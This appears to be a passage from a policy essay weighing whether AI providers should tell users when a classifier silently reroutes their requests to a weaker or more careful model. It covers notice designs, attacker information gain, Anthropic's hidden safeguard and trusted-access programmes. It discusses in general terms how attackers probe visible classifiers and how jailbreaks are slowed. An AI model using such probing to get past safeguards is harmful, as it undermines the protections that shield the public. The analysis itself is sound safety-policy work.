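| How often he guesses correctly | Information from the reply | How many times more he learns from a notice |
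|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | About 140 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | About 8 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | About 2 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | About 1.1 |

Not telling users could slow an attacker enormously in the first case but hardly at all in the last. Slightly weakening the same model is probably nearer the top of the table, and switching to a much weaker model on a hard task is probably nearer the bottom. Commenters on the essay disagreed about where well-funded attackers would fall. One thought that China would quickly learn to recognise weakened answers, while another doubted that people who had never seen the model's best work could recognise them.

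Slowing attackers down has some value. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. But it has other ways to do this that work even when the user can see the flag. It keeps traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and it charges for some refusals. Hiding notices in one product also achieves little if the same provider shows them in another. Anthropic would be doing this if it hid fallbacks in its apps but still told developers the category of each refusal.

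### Delayed, coarse and account-level notices

A provider could delay the notice, for example until the next day. This would slow an attacker's learning while still helping researchers clean up their data and letting users appeal, but the notice would come too late for anyone who had already acted on the answer.

A coarse notice gives the general subject, such as biology, but not what triggered the classifier. An attacker still learns that the classifier was triggered but learns less about which requests trigger it, so a coarse notice only partly meets the objection that notices help attackers. Honest users lose little, because they still know to check the answer.

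With an account-level notice, a user might learn that a weaker model answered 12 of her 80 questions that week, but not which ones. Like a policy notice, this would leave her relying on all the weak answers, because under the earlier assumptions a 15% share is too low to make checking worthwhile. An attacker would learn only the overall share of requests that went to the weaker model.

Of the three, only the coarse notice reaches a user while she is deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

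### Anthropic's case for a hidden safeguard

When Anthropic explained in June 2026 why it had hidden the safeguard on AI development, its argument concerned harmless users as well as attackers.

1. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it.
2. To withstand this, a visible safeguard has to cover more requests near the dangerous ones.
3. The wider it reaches, the more harmless requests it flags.
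4. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it affects fewer harmless users.

The best reply is that a hidden flag does more harm than a visible one, so counting flags isn't enough. In the earlier example, the harm of a fallback to a harmless user was 3 if she knew about it and 6.5 if she didn't. With those figures, hiding the safeguard helps harmless users only if a visible one would flag more than twice as many of them.

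Suppose a hidden safeguard would flag 30 of every 100,000 harmless requests and a visible one would flag 300. The total harm to users would be 195 units with the hidden safeguard and 900 with the visible one, so hiding it looks much better.

But a hidden safeguard also harms people whose requests are never flagged. If they know that Anthropic secretly weakens some answers, they may start checking strong answers that didn't need it. In the earlier example, each needless check is a net loss of 1.5, so checking 470 strong answers, fewer than one answer in 200, would cancel the 705 saved by hiding the safeguard.

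The reaction in June suggests that suspicion can spread at least that far among AI researchers. Some hesitated to use the model at all, which could be worse for them than having to run a few checks. In the essay's transcript, Fable 5 also wrote that uncertainty "tends to spread further than the intervention itself".

A provider could prevent the suspicion by keeping the whole policy secret, but then users would have no warning, and the policy would probably do more damage if they discovered it than if the provider had announced it. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Announcing them was more honest than hiding them, but it also gave every AI researcher a reason to suspect that an intervention had caused a bad answer.

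*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hidden safeguards are harder to get around, Anthropic would use them for AI development and not for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. One possible answer is that hidden weakening would have been intolerable in biology, because the classifier at launch caught so many ordinary health questions. If so, silence is acceptable only when a safeguard catches very few harmless people. Outsiders can't check whether a hidden safeguard meets that condition.

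### Notices that sound like accusations, or that nobody reads

A message saying that a safety system has flagged a conversation can feel like an accusation. A biologist may just be annoyed, but someone who has just confided that he can't cope might conclude that he has done something wrong, or that the chatbot is passing him on to someone else, and stop talking. If that happened often, event notices would harm some of the people the routing was meant to protect.

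The risk of upsetting someone in distress is a good reason to word notices carefully, but a weak reason to omit them. A small label could name the model without mentioning danger, and the provider could explain elsewhere that a more careful model handles some sensitive conversations. Without a label, a person used to one model's manner may still notice the change, as ChatGPT users did in 2025, and may find it more upsetting because it is unexplained. The security argument for silence also has little force here, because a person in distress is not usually trying to get past a classifier.

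The other practical objection is alarm fatigue, since people ignore notices they see every day. But even if nobody reads a notice when it appears, users can check it later if an answer turns out to be wrong.

Some complaints that seem to be about notices are about the effort of switching back to the original model. One user quoted by frb1 objected to having to stop the reply, reopen the model menu, choose Fable again and retry. Anthropic could make switching back easier while still telling users that their request was rerouted.

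### Fallback or no access at all

Anthropic's argument for fallback itself is that it let the company release Fable 5 sooner. If the alternative to a clumsy fallback was no Fable 5 for anyone, people outside the restricted fields gained a better model, and biologists could still use the Opus models they had before.

This is a strong defence of fallback, but its weak point is that the company decides what the alternative is. The company could have released the model later, or to fewer people. The essay's author conceded in the comments that a restricted Fable 5 was better than none, but noted that researchers were comparing it with earlier releases, which had let them use the newest models for their work.

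However, this argument doesn't justify silence. Fallback may be better than no access whether or not users are told about it, so the comparison doesn't show that silence is better than an announcement. To defend silence this way, a provider would have to show that it couldn't have released the model with notices.

Anthropic came close to claiming this when it said that hidden safeguards let it release Fable 5 quickly. Yet it announced the biology and cybersecurity fallbacks from the first day, and within about two days it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one without first withdrawing the model. Anthropic said this change led to more false positives.

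Not telling users also undermines the claim that nobody ends up worse off. A biologist who knows that Opus will answer her questions can choose Opus herself and pay half as much, but an engineer who doesn't know that Anthropic is weakening Fable 5's answers will keep paying Fable 5's price for them.

### Four designs and three users

Three cases help compare four designs: the graduate student with the question about the viral shell, an attacker who asks a similar question because he wants to make a dangerous virus, and a man who writes to a chatbot late at night that he can't cope. Every design except refusal has another model answer, a weaker one for the student and the attacker and a more careful one for the man in distress.

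| Design | Student | Attacker | Man in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event notice with a reason | Knows to check the answer and can dispute the flag | Learns that the check fired | Gets a careful reply but may feel judged |
| Event notice without a reason | Knows to check the answer but not what to dispute | Learns that the check fired | Gets a careful reply with a neutral label |
| Policy notice only | Doesn't know which answers to check | Has to guess from the reply | Gets a careful reply but may be unsettled by a change of tone |
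| Refusal | Gets no answer but isn't misled | Learns that the check fired and gets no help | Gets no help |

Giving a broad reason, such as "biology", helps the student more than the attacker. The student may not know that an old file or a stored memory triggered the classifier, and the category gives her somewhere to start looking. The attacker already knows what he asked for, so he learns almost nothing new. A notice that pointed to the exact passage would help the student more, but it would also show the attacker more about what the classifier detects.

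The policy notice is useful to specialists. If Anthropic's documentation states that most molecular design questions go to a weaker model, a molecular biologist can assume that hers did. The notice does not help people who trigger the classifier only occasionally, such as a programmer whose routine debugging resembles an attack.

Refusal gives the attacker the least help, but it is no more secret than an event notice. It makes sense when even the weaker model's answer would be dangerous, or when the provider has no suitable substitute. For example, Anthropic refuses attempts to extract the internal reasoning of its newer Opus models. Refusal is the worst of the four options for the man in distress.

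A provider can use different designs for different subjects. For the student, the benefit of a general reason seems to outweigh the little information it reveals. For the man in distress, a neutral label is probably better than a stated reason, because he needs a good reply more than an explanation of how the system classified his message.

### Trusted access

All four designs leave the student without the strong model's answer. A classifier judges mainly what she asked, but a trusted-access programme also lets the provider consider who she is. In the earlier examples, about 0.9% of flagged requests were harmful, and falling back to the weaker model was worthwhile when the risk exceeded about 0.03%. If checking identity and purpose made those who passed about thirty times less likely to be malicious, their risk would fall to about that threshold, and the provider should give them the full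 answer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers vetted security professionals three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
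| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

Applicants give up some privacy. Individuals have to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme with the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who holds an account. As a result, people can no longer do this kind of research anonymously.

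Biologists have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic's life-sciences programme accepts organisations, and OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* tells applicants to ask their account representative, which a student with a personal subscription is unlikely to have. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use, and it still blocks help with weapons after granting access.

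The main objection to trusted access is that it gives AI companies power over other people's work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and that selective access lets them restrict dangerous abilities while still making money from them. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model. The companies don't necessarily charge extra for access, since the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* start at the same level as those for the restricted Fable 5.2. But a security firm that fails the vetting may lose customers to one that passes.

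OpenAI has tried to answer this concern in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), where it says it wants clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks because it doesn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". At the time, it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Objective criteria would limit favouritism, but OpenAI still writes them. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An independent appeal would address the concern more directly.

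Trusted access can't replace notices, because people have no reason to apply for it until they know a classifier is affecting their work. Approved members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can still have requests blocked by mistake. People asking about their own cancer also shouldn't have to prove a professional purpose.

Verifying users could make notices safer. In the essay's transcript, Fable 5 suggested telling verified users about each intervention, even where the provider hid it from everyone else. A provider could adapt this by giving everyone a general notice and also telling verified users which passage or file triggered the check. A verified laboratory could then fix a false alarm quickly, while an anonymous attacker would learn only that a check had been triggered.
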